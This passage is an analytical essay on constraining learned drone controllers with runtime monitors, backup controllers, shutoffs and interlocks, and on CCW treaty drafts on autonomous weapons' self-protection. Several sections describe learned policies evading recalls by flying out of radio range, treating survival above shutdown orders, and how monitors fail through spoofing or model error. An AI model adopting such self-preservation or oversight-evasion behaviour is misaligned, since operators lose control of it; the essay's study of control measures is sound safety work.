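Suppose the example drone is 3 kilometres from the eastern edge of its box, flying at 200 metres a second, when it detects a missile coming from the west. The policy turns the drone east, towards a town beyond the edge, because that gives the drone the best chance of outrunning the missile.

A monitor that waits for a drone to cross the edge of its permitted area acts too late to keep it inside. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between obeying a limit now and being able to keep obeying it. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but the driver can no longer avoid the crash.

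The drone's backup manoeuvre is a hard turn into a circle inside the box. A winged aircraft can't stop in the air, so circling is its equivalent of parking. The turn needs a distance from the edge of

d = R(1 − cos θ) + vt sin θ + e

where R is the radius of the turn, θ the angle between the drone's path and the edge, v its speed, t the delay before the turn begins and e the possible error in its position. With a radius of 1,500 metres, a delay of one second and an error of 300 metres, a drone flying straight at the edge needs 2,000 metres. One approaching at 30 degrees needs about 600.

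Many times a second, the monitor takes the policy's next command, predicts where it would put the drone, and simulates the backup turn from there. If the turn stays inside the box and ends in the circle, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the vehicle safe, and control switches to the backup at the region's boundary. In this example the drone reaches that boundary after five seconds and turns back. The policy may still be commanding a turn to the east, but its commands no longer reach the control surfaces.

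The designers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If the backup keeps control until the drone has settled into its circle, the missile has an easy target. If the backup lets go as soon as the policy's commands are safe again, the policy may head straight back to the edge, and the two controllers may alternate so quickly that they wear out the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues describe a smoother method, which picks the command u that minimises

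‖u − u_policy‖²

among those that leave the drone enough room to recover. The drone's path then bends until it runs along the edge, where a turn back needs no room beyond the position error, and the policy can go on evading. The missile may still hit it because the monitor kept it in the box. Commanders who set that limit have accepted the possible loss of a drone to keep it away from the town.

The backup controller can be simple because it only has to keep the system safe and needn't match the learned controller's abilities, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). Engineers don't always have to verify the backup beforehand, either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which software checks each manoeuvre during operation. In simulations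 of this design, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

A proof of this kind covers a mathematical model of the aircraft. If damage to a wing widens the drone's turn to 2,500 metres and the monitor still assumes 1,500, the drone could overshoot the edge by up to a kilometre.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose the drone would hit a hill if it turned back into the box. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that has a separate recovery for each limit and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. It might avoid the hill by leaving the box. That would be a grade 2 breach, and verified software would have caused it by putting the drone's survival above the boundary. A system that handles both limits together could search for a turn that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

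### What each limit depends on

A geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, is only one of the limits that engineers can enforce outside the policy.

| Limit | Behaviour it blocks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Leaving the area to escape a threat | Knowing where the drone is |
| Mission timer | Carrying on after the two hours | A clock the policy can't reset, and fuel for the way home |
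| Engagement limit | Striking a second target | A count kept outside the learned software |
| Weapon-release interlock | Firing outside the area or at a forbidden target | Sensors that detect the forbidden condition |
| Frozen weights | Learning in service to avoid recalls or fire sooner | Control over software updates |
| Separate shutoff | Ignoring or disabling an order to stop | A radio link, and circuits the policy can't reach |

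An enemy can attack the geofence by jamming satellite navigation. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the errors add up. If they grow by 2.5 kilometres an hour, the possible error is 5 kilometres by the end of the mission, and a drone flying straight at the edge needs a margin of 6.7 kilometres instead of 2. The area where it may fly in any direction shrinks from 81% of the box to 44%. Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, could be worse, because the monitor might estimate a small error and record the drone as inside its box while it flies over the town. Comparing the signals with a camera or a terrain map would help detect spoofing.

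A clock is much harder for an enemy to disturb. But even a timer enforced outside the controller can make the final minutes more dangerous, as in the earlier deadline example. Designers could hide the time from the policy, but the policy might learn to estimate it from the fuel gauge.

The simplest way to limit engagements is to load only one strike missile. The interceptors need a separate count, because if a single count covered both weapons, shooting down an incoming missile would use up the drone's only permitted strike.

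Interlocks work best with conditions that are easy to measure. They can cut power to the release mechanism when the drone is outside the box, after two hours, or whenever the drone aims at its own base. The last condition would have stopped the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story. Preventing a drone from firing at a launcher's crew inside the box is harder. The interlock could require a second detector to confirm that the target transmits like a radar. If the policy and the detector each accept 5% of false targets and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false target 0.25% of the time. The errors may not be independent, however, because a decoy that transmits like a radar might fool both.

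Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Freezing them after certification ensures that the drone flies with the policy the testers examined, and it prevents the policy from learning to avoid recalls as A2C did in the gridworld. New behaviour can still appear, because the same weights can produce bad behaviour in a situation the tests didn't include. Some policies also keep a memory of earlier events in the flight, so their behaviour can change during the flight even though their weights don't.

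The shutoff has to be out of the policy's reach, unlike the buttons in the gridworld and the robot dog's room. A separate processor could receive the shutoff order, check its signature and disconnect the policy. *Certified Control* similarly requires safety controllers to be isolated from the main controller and able to veto it. The shutoff should cut power to the weapons and hand the aircraft to the backup controller, but leave the engine running, because the drone might otherwise fall on somebody. No order can reach a drone that flies behind a ridge, so a monitor with a terrain map could treat the loss of radio reception as another boundary.

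### Protection that ranks last

The F-16 already carries a runtime assurance system that protects the aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out at the third call, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

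Preventing such crashes was the third priority, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere", according to both Hobbs and colleagues and Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

The designers turned each priority into specific rules. Under the first, the manoeuvre must not put the aircraft out of control, and it must not start during aerial refuelling or when a supporting system has failed. Under the second, the pilot can switch the system off, and it must not activate during landings. In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would regard as interference by having them dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less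 than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

A pilot told researchers that one false activation would probably make pilots turn the safety system off. A system that reacted earlier might therefore have prevented fewer crashes in service, even if it prevented more in a simulator.

Auto GCAS has a good record of saves, although the latest figures come from its manufacturer. Shapiro wrote in about 2016 that the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. By July 2020 it had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm repeated those numbers as a minimum in December 2026,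 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the U.S. Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. The counts of saves do not include crashes that the system failed to prevent or any false activations.

Lockheed's page also quotes praise for the system from Tucker Hamilton, then a lieutenant colonel in charge of F-35 testing. Years later, Hamilton told the story of the drone that killed its operator.

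A weapon designer could copy the order of priorities but would have to redefine the first one. "Harm" in the Auto GCAS requirements means harm to the pilot, the aircraft and its components. This definition largely leaves out people on the ground, because an aircraft that pulls away from the ground seldom endangers them. An interceptor missile does endanger people outside the aircraft. An approaching missile is also much harder to identify than the ground, which is already mapped, and a system could mistake a friendly helicopter for a missile.

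### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. According to The Air Current, a safety system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. When the aircraft nears a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said a trip can be disconcerting because things still seem to be going wrong for a moment before they improve. The school left this system unchanged when DARPA and the Air Force began flying learned agents in late 2022.

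The agents flew 21 missions before the first dogfights against crewed F-16s in September 2023, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's manager for the programme, said that the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI on those missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. That is encouraging, but the automatic trips may have disconnected an agent without the pilots doing anything. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that supplied agents, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the rules for stopping a fight. It gives near-zero violations as an aim but reports no measured rate.

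Hefron also disclosed that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft until it broke, and that the team added one before the flights. If nobody had noticed the omission, the agents' training would not have taught them to avoid such overloads, and only a limit outside the agents could have protected the aircraft.

The safety trips made rapid changes possible. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school flies, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and an official quoted by AFRL said teams could update an agent and fly it again within hours. This is almost the opposite of freezing the weights, but it makes sense in a test programme with a pilot aboard and no live weapons, where the main danger is losing control of the aircraft. The trips keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, so an agent that fired at the wrong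 aircraft while staying within that envelope would not set one off.

The school has also flown an agent trained specifically for self-protection. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that an AI system on the X-62A evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile in late 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes more than 100 test points (planned conditions that a flight has to cover). The company reports that the agent's behaviour carried over well from the simulator, but it gives no figure for safety trips. That figure would be particularly useful because an agent trained to evade missiles is more likely than most to approach the limits.

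Other tests focused on the limits themselves. In September 2024, a human pilot flew the X-62A with a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a geofence around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A, and the researchers had to tune the filter before it prevented every violation. Both results support the same method, but neither came from a real aircraft under a learned controller that was trying to leave its area.

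### Approval and veto

An operator can also limit a drone from outside the policy. Like the Patriot in its two modes, a drone can wait for approval or attack unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator doesn't respond because they are busy, confused or cut off, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, while one that attacks unless vetoed can go ahead.

Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, each of which proposes an attack every five minutes, and a proper check takes 40 seconds. The operator has 400 seconds of checking to do every 300 seconds. If each attack needs the operator's approval, a queue builds up and some targets escape. If attacks proceed unless the operator vetoes them, at least a quarter go ahead without a proper check.

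Self-defence leaves even less time. A missile that comes into view at 10 kilometres and approaches at 1,000 metres a second arrives in ten seconds. Even pilots in the cockpit react too late to some dangers. Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel and physician who reviewed the case for Auto GCAS, told Shapiro that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft had occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. Commanders can require approval for the strike on the radar, but they will usually have to authorise the interceptor in advance, so human approval does least to restrain the shots a drone fires to protect itself.

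Even when operators have enough time, they may approve attacks they shouldn't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it properly, and the Patriot crew's training had encouraged it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, while one who has grown used to agreeing and catches only 20% lets 40 through. A more accurate drone makes fewer errors, but it also gives the operator less practice at finding them. Commanders could measure the effect by planting known false targets among the proposals in exercises.

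People can also trust a machine too little. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes mistakes. An operator who has just seen a false alarm might veto the next valid attack or switch off a protective function that works.

Some governments are reconsidering how much human approval to require. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. It also reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

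### When the link fails

Without a communications link, nobody can approve or veto the drone's actions. The drone can return, land, destroy itself or continue, and each choice puts different people at risk.

Returning home is usually the least dangerous choice for civilians if the route avoids towns and the weapons are locked. It also carries a risk for the drone's own side, because an aircraft that flies towards friendly air defences and doesn't answer them looks much like the Tornado did to the Patriot crew. The drone should therefore follow a corridor that the air defence crews know about.

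Landing at once shortens the flight but may leave live missiles in a field where a farmer or a child can find them. The enemy may also recover the drone. A winged drone needs a runway or a parachute to land without crashing.

Self-destruction keeps the technology out of enemy hands. It endangers hardly anyone over an empty desert, but over a city the explosion and falling wreckage could kill people. To avoid this, the drone would need a map of safe places and a reliable way to determine its position, which jamming may have disabled along with the radio link. Designers would also need to set a waiting time so that a short radio failure doesn't destroy an expensive aircraft unnecessarily.

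Of these choices, only continuing the attack lets a drone deliberately kill people after the operator has lost control, as the drones near Bakhmut reportedly did. The danger grows with time since the last contact. A field hospital may have opened beside the radar, or a ceasefire may have begun, and no message about either can reach the drone. The added risk may be small if the target is a fixed radar and the link fails a minute before impact, but it is much larger if the drone is searching for soldiers an hour after its last message.

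A sensible combination would be to lock the strike missile as soon as the link fails, have the drone wait a minute for the link to return and then fly home, and crash it in empty country only as a last resort. Whether to lock the interceptor is a harder decision, because locking it would protect friendly aircraft along the route but would mean losing some drones.

The choice also affects what the policy learns. In the earlier example, the drone learned from recalls to fly behind a ridge, out of radio range, because it could continue its attack there. If a separate controller sends the drone home whenever the link fails, the ridge route scores −10 instead of 60, and the drone learns to stay in contact under the same reward. The drawback is that the enemy could then end missions by jamming the link.

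### What tests can establish

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still be just over 10%. If n independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a drone ignores fewer than one recall in 1,000, they would need it to obey about 3,000 recalls in realistic conditions without ignoring any.

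Commercial aviation sets a far stricter standard for its worst failures, about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through flight testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 drones flying day and night.

Simulators can produce that many flights, but only under conditions that people have programmed into them. The X-62A's agents practised in billions of simulated engagements. Running more of the early ones would not have revealed that the agents might break the aircraft, because the simulator didn't represent that danger.

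Random tests can also miss a failure that needs a rare combination of events. Suppose a drone ignores a recall only when it arrives within a few seconds of a missile warning, and the two coincide on one flight in 10,000. Testers who run 3,000 random flights have about a 74% chance of never seeing the combination. They can instead create it on purpose, as the X-62A pilot did when attacking the filter's limits. This is a much better way to find faults, but the results don't show how often a fault will occur in service, because the testers chose the conditions.

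Reliability figures also depend on what testers count as a failure. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries by Auto GCAS in tests "without a single failure", while Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which would imply about 33 failures in that many attempts. The two figures probably measure different things, so a buyer who saw only one could badly misjudge the system.

Runtime assurance makes part of the problem easier, because engineers can analyse a small monitor far more thoroughly than a large network. Testers can then concentrate on whether the sensors, the map and the model of the aircraft are accurate enough. ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a standard for using runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against relying on it without some confidence in the main controller.

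Certification is weaker for a weapon that keeps learning after deployment, because the tests were done on an earlier version of its policy. Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security Newswire that an enemy could also use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to distort what such a weapon learns. Engineers could freeze the policy in the field, train a new version at base and repeat the tests before installing it. That delays every improvement, and an air force will be tempted to skip some tests if the enemy is learning to shoot down its drones.

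A monitor that doesn't depend on the policy can keep enforcing the geofence and the timer after each update, but it can't prevent changes in behavior that stay within those limits. After a week of attacks, a drone might learn to fire its interceptor when it is 60% sure that an object is hostile instead of 90%. The monitor wouldn't block the shot, because the drone would still be inside its geofence and its two-hour limit.

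## Rules set by states and the place of self-protection in them

States could agree to ban the kind of learning that a geofence and a timer can't prevent. For more than ten years they have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, so far non-binding, that include a limit on how far a weapon may change its own mission.

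### Two clauses in the December draft

Two clauses in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 are directly relevant to self-protection. The first calls on states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The second calls on them to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

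If the drone lowers its confidence threshold for firing from 90% to 60%, the draft's clause on mission parameters can be read as either forbidding or allowing the change, depending on whether the threshold counts as a parameter. It is not among the four limits that the draft lists. The drone's makers could argue that its mission is the same because it still fires only at incoming missiles. A helicopter pilot might reply that the drone was authorised to shoot at near-certain missiles and now shoots at possible ones, which are a different type of target.

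The clause also applies only to changing a limit. A drone that leaves its permitted area to evade a missile breaks the limit without changing the coordinates in its memory. A separate clause, on limiting the area of operation, covers that case.

The clause also does not cover a goal that the drone acquired before deployment. If trainers set the survival term too high, a drone will turn back from dangerous attacks on its first flight without modifying any parameter. Another paragraph could have applied to those trainers, because it required states to take all these measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of a weapon.

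The words "and/or" weaken the clause on deactivation. A drone without an antenna could satisfy the clause with a timer that blows up the drone after two hours. If the drone's policy can't interfere with it, the timer defeats any aim of surviving beyond the mission. But an operator who learned after ten minutes that a field hospital had opened beside the radar could not call off the drone. The clause also requires only that a way of stopping the weapon exists, so makers would not have to check whether the weapon gains by evading deactivation, as the drone that flew behind a ridge did.

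### What changed in September 2026

By the group's last session, which began on 31 August, the clause on mission parameters ruled out any modification that a human had not carried out or authorised. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Israel wanted the clause to rule out only modifications that would violate international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. Israel's delegate argued that a system might lawfully update itself within constraints set in advance, with no human involved at the time.

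The difference matters for a drone fleeing a missile. If the drone extends its own box by ten kilometres over empty desert and shoots nobody, it has changed its mission without authorisation. The draft would forbid this, but Israel's version would allow it because the drone has not violated IHL.

China had a different objection. It feared that a rule against changing the parameters after activation might amount to requiring constant human control.

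The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the clause but apparently changed its threshold. According to another United Nations (2026) transcript, he presented a revised draft on 3 September and explained that it now used the term "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" is not obviously clearer. Moving one edge of a 40-kilometre box by 200 metres changes its area by only 0.5%, but the change could still be material if there is a village in that strip.

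Delegations also disagreed about whether people must be able to stop a weapon after launching it. Ireland proposed that the humans who judge an attack to be lawful should remain able to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The drone's interceptor has the same problem. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon might still abort it by itself. Norway thought these worries rested on a misreading, because it interpreted the proposal as requiring this ability only when the law requires people to make a judgement.

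Pakistan's delegate argued that the choice of words mattered because, if the rule only requires people to act with care, a diligent commander has complied "whatever the system was capable of doing". A commander who plans a strike carefully and launches a drone that ignores recalls has shown care but cannot stop the drone. A duty of care is therefore a poor substitute for a working override when a weapon may resist orders.

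Some states did not regard the measures as requirements. Israel proposed introducing them with the words "can include, where appropriate", and Canada said they were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC's delegate replied that every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures, even if the details vary, and that they already reflect how armed forces use existing weapons. The delegate also wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had dropped from his suggested text. Norway called such a limit a very practical safeguard if the weapon needs new authorisation after reaching it. With this safeguard, the drone could shoot down only a limited number of harmless objects before a person looked at what it was doing.

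The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed some fundamental changes at the last minute.

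The wording on predictability had already been deleted once, from an earlier draft. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) urged the group to restore it. It was back by July, and the ICRC called it essential. In September, several delegations still questioned how predictable a weapon had to be. According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore, France and Australia wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" again.

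Of these deletions, those of predictability and of design and development probably matter most for self-protection. A duty to make a weapon predictable would give its makers a reason to find out whether training had taught it to avoid recalls. In den Bosch told a later United Nations meeting that the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and that it includes measures for reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life. A state could take these provisions as grounds for testing how a drone responds to recalls under fire, but it could also decide that a good operator's manual satisfied them.

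### Türkiye's condition

On the last day, a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye gave its interpretation of paragraph 36D, which appears to be the clause on modifying mission parameters. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The transcript is machine-generated, and the UN does not treat it as an official record, so the exact words may differ.

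The chair agreed to put the statement on record. Nobody responded when he asked whether anyone else wished to speak, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the delegates were about to leave for a final round of bargaining. Such a statement makes Türkiye's reading of the text known to other states but does not bind them to it.

The reading is reasonable, because a rule against a weapon rewriting its own mission should not prevent an aircraft from releasing flares, and commanders have to authorise some defences in advance. But the statement doesn't specify how detailed the authorisation must be. A commander might authorise a drone to intercept missiles within its assigned area for two hours, or might authorise it to defend itself. The broader authorisation could cover firing at a launcher's crew, a patrol boat or a farmer with a shotgun.

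The phrase "previously authorized by a human being" also does not specify who gives the authorisation or when. It could be the commander of the mission, or an engineer who set a default at the factory years earlier without knowing where the drone would fly.

Orders may also conflict. A commander might authorise self-protection before take-off and later order the drone, now stranded, to blow itself up. Most officers would assume that the later order takes priority, but a drone with a survival term in its objective scores higher by treating the earlier authorisation as still in force. Palisade's experiments with language models showed that behaviour can depend heavily on whether somebody has stated the priority explicitly. Türkiye's statement concerns autonomous functions within the mission and doesn't address a conflict with an order to deactivate.

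Türkiye also attached broader conditions. It accepted the text as a technical reference and does not think it creates new obligations or requires constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, therefore, even narrower wording on self-protection would not have changed what the law requires. It also does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument.

### The American directive

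The U.S. Department of Defense has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or consult an operator. This rule would apply to a drone that chases a radar out of its assigned area, but less clearly to one that flees the area, because a fleeing drone isn't engaging anything until it fires.

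The directive is more lenient than it once was about weapons that defend machines. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defended bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The drone's interceptor could therefore qualify, although it would still need testing and a legal review.

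To qualify, the weapon must have an operator who can intervene, and it may select only equipment as a target. Both conditions are less strict than they sound. If a missile arrives in ten seconds, the operator has hardly any time to intervene. A missile launcher is equipment, so a drone that fires at the launcher appears to meet the second condition even if it kills the crew beside it. A drone that selected the crew as its target would need the senior reviews, but the directive does not prohibit such a weapon.

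The Department also calls for new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates. This requirement comes closer than the UN draft to covering the drone whose firing threshold fell from 90% to 60%, but it helps only if someone notices the change. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the Department can rewrite it without any other country's agreement.

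### China's unacceptable weapons

China has come closer than the United States to naming goals beyond the mission as a reason for a ban. In a 2022 working paper for the UN group, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five characteristics. Such weapons are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they have started, and kill regardless of conditions and targets. They also evolve, meaning that they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

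A weapon that nobody can terminate and that evolves in this way sounds much like the one that worries Omohundro and Bostrom. But China appears to put a weapon in this category only if it has all five characteristics. The example drone would fall outside the category even if it had learned to ignore every recall, because it attacks one model of radar and does not kill indiscriminately. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so most would lose little by giving it up.

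Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among the countries that wanted new law, but notes that China has supported a ban only on the use of such weapons. A ban on use alone would still let a state train a weapon of this kind and store it.

In the September 2026 debate, China proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", since some small weapons switch themselves off when they lose contact. That is sensible for cheap munitions, which may not need a separate command. But the wording is softer than that of the 2022 paper, because it would let each developer decide, while the paper described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time.

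### Shooting people to protect a machine

Neither the American directive nor China's paper settles when a drone may shoot a person to protect itself. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law governs that question. According to the December draft, its obligations fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. A drone therefore has no right of self-defence of its own, and the legality of its fire depends on whether the people who authorised it could lawfully have attacked the person targeted.

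Enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets whether or not they are threatening anyone at the time, so a commander may attack a launcher's crew without claiming that the drone was in danger. But IHL protects soldiers who are surrendering or are out of action because of wounds or sickness, as well as medical and religious personnel. A drone that treats anyone near a launcher as a threat could easily kill someone in these groups. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of IHL violations.

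Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. If the drone comes down in a field, three villagers might walk towards it, one out of curiosity, one to collect scrap metal and one to take its sensors to the enemy. At most the third is taking a direct part, but all three look the same on the drone's camera. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Türkiye and the United States have not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But if the survival term in the drone's reward equals the penalty for harm, the drone fires at anyone who is more likely than not to destroy it.

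An attack on a lawful target may also kill civilians. The attack is unlawful if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Saving a drone can count as a military advantage, but the law doesn't specify how much civilian harm this can justify. A drone's makers assign relative values to the two when they set the penalties in its reward function. If losing the drone carries the same penalty as harming an innocent person, the makers have in effect valued one drone at one casualty, and an investigator could find both numbers in the training code.

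Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking a target again. Arguably, more precautions are feasible when there is no crew to protect. If the Patriot crew had waited and the missile had been real, people might have died, whereas a drone that waits usually risks only itself. On this reading, the robotic restraint Arkin argues for would become a legal duty. The duty would have limits, because losing a drone that is shielding a crewed aircraft could lead to the pilot's death.

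The ICRC wants to replace many of these judgements with a prohibition. In an August 2026 paper, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, which it says include missiles. The drone could then keep its interceptor but not use it on the villagers. The ban would also cover a stranded drone that explodes when somebody touches it, so it goes further than the existing rule on anti-handling devices. The proposal would still let the drone destroy a launcher with its crew alongside. The July draft contained neither the ban nor the restriction.

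Outside armed conflict, the law gives machines much less protection. Human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons aimed at people would probably fail to meet this standard. Under UN principles for police adopted in 1990, officers may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Protecting a drone alone doesn't justify such force, however much the drone cost. If somebody attacks a border-patrol drone with a rock, it may fly away, but it may not shoot them unless its loss would put lives at risk.

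The rules are less settled for clashes between states that are not at war. In June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, because that was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He was making a political decision about retaliation, which is different from firing at an incoming missile. But an armed drone authorised to defend itself by attacking the launch site could have killed people there before any president could decide whether to respond.

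The UN text is unlikely to help with police drones, because neither of two descriptions of its scope extends to peacetime. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. In den Bosch described the scope as international law applicable in armed conflict, which Norway took to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

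### Two more years

The CCW's member states met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating binding rules, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote the rest.

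Russia had already explained its opposition at the preparatory meeting in September. It argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose what form it takes. This would let every government decide how much a weapon may do to protect itself.

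In November the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference chose "develop" instead. A News reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

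Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate at once. It pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Many of those states were evidently not among the 76 that Human Rights Watch counted in September, so the size of the majority depends on exactly what governments are asked to support.

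The mandate is stronger than the one from 2021 because the group now has to produce an instrument. The 2021 conference authorised only ten days of talks in 2022, to consider proposals and develop possible measures, after Russia, the United States, India and Israel had blocked negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. The new instrument could restore a paragraph on manufacturing and related activities that was deleted from the September text. Brazil and Austria both regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected later talks to resolve the issue.

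States that lose patience with the CCW could write a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would not need the consent of Russia or the United States and could adopt stricter rules on deactivation and on force against people. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and several of the countries investing most heavily in these weapons would probably stay out. The CCW's rule on anti-handling devices shows that its members can agree by consensus to limit a self-protective function, at least when the limit is narrow and technical. A rule that no weapon may protect itself against a valid order to shut down would be similarly narrow.
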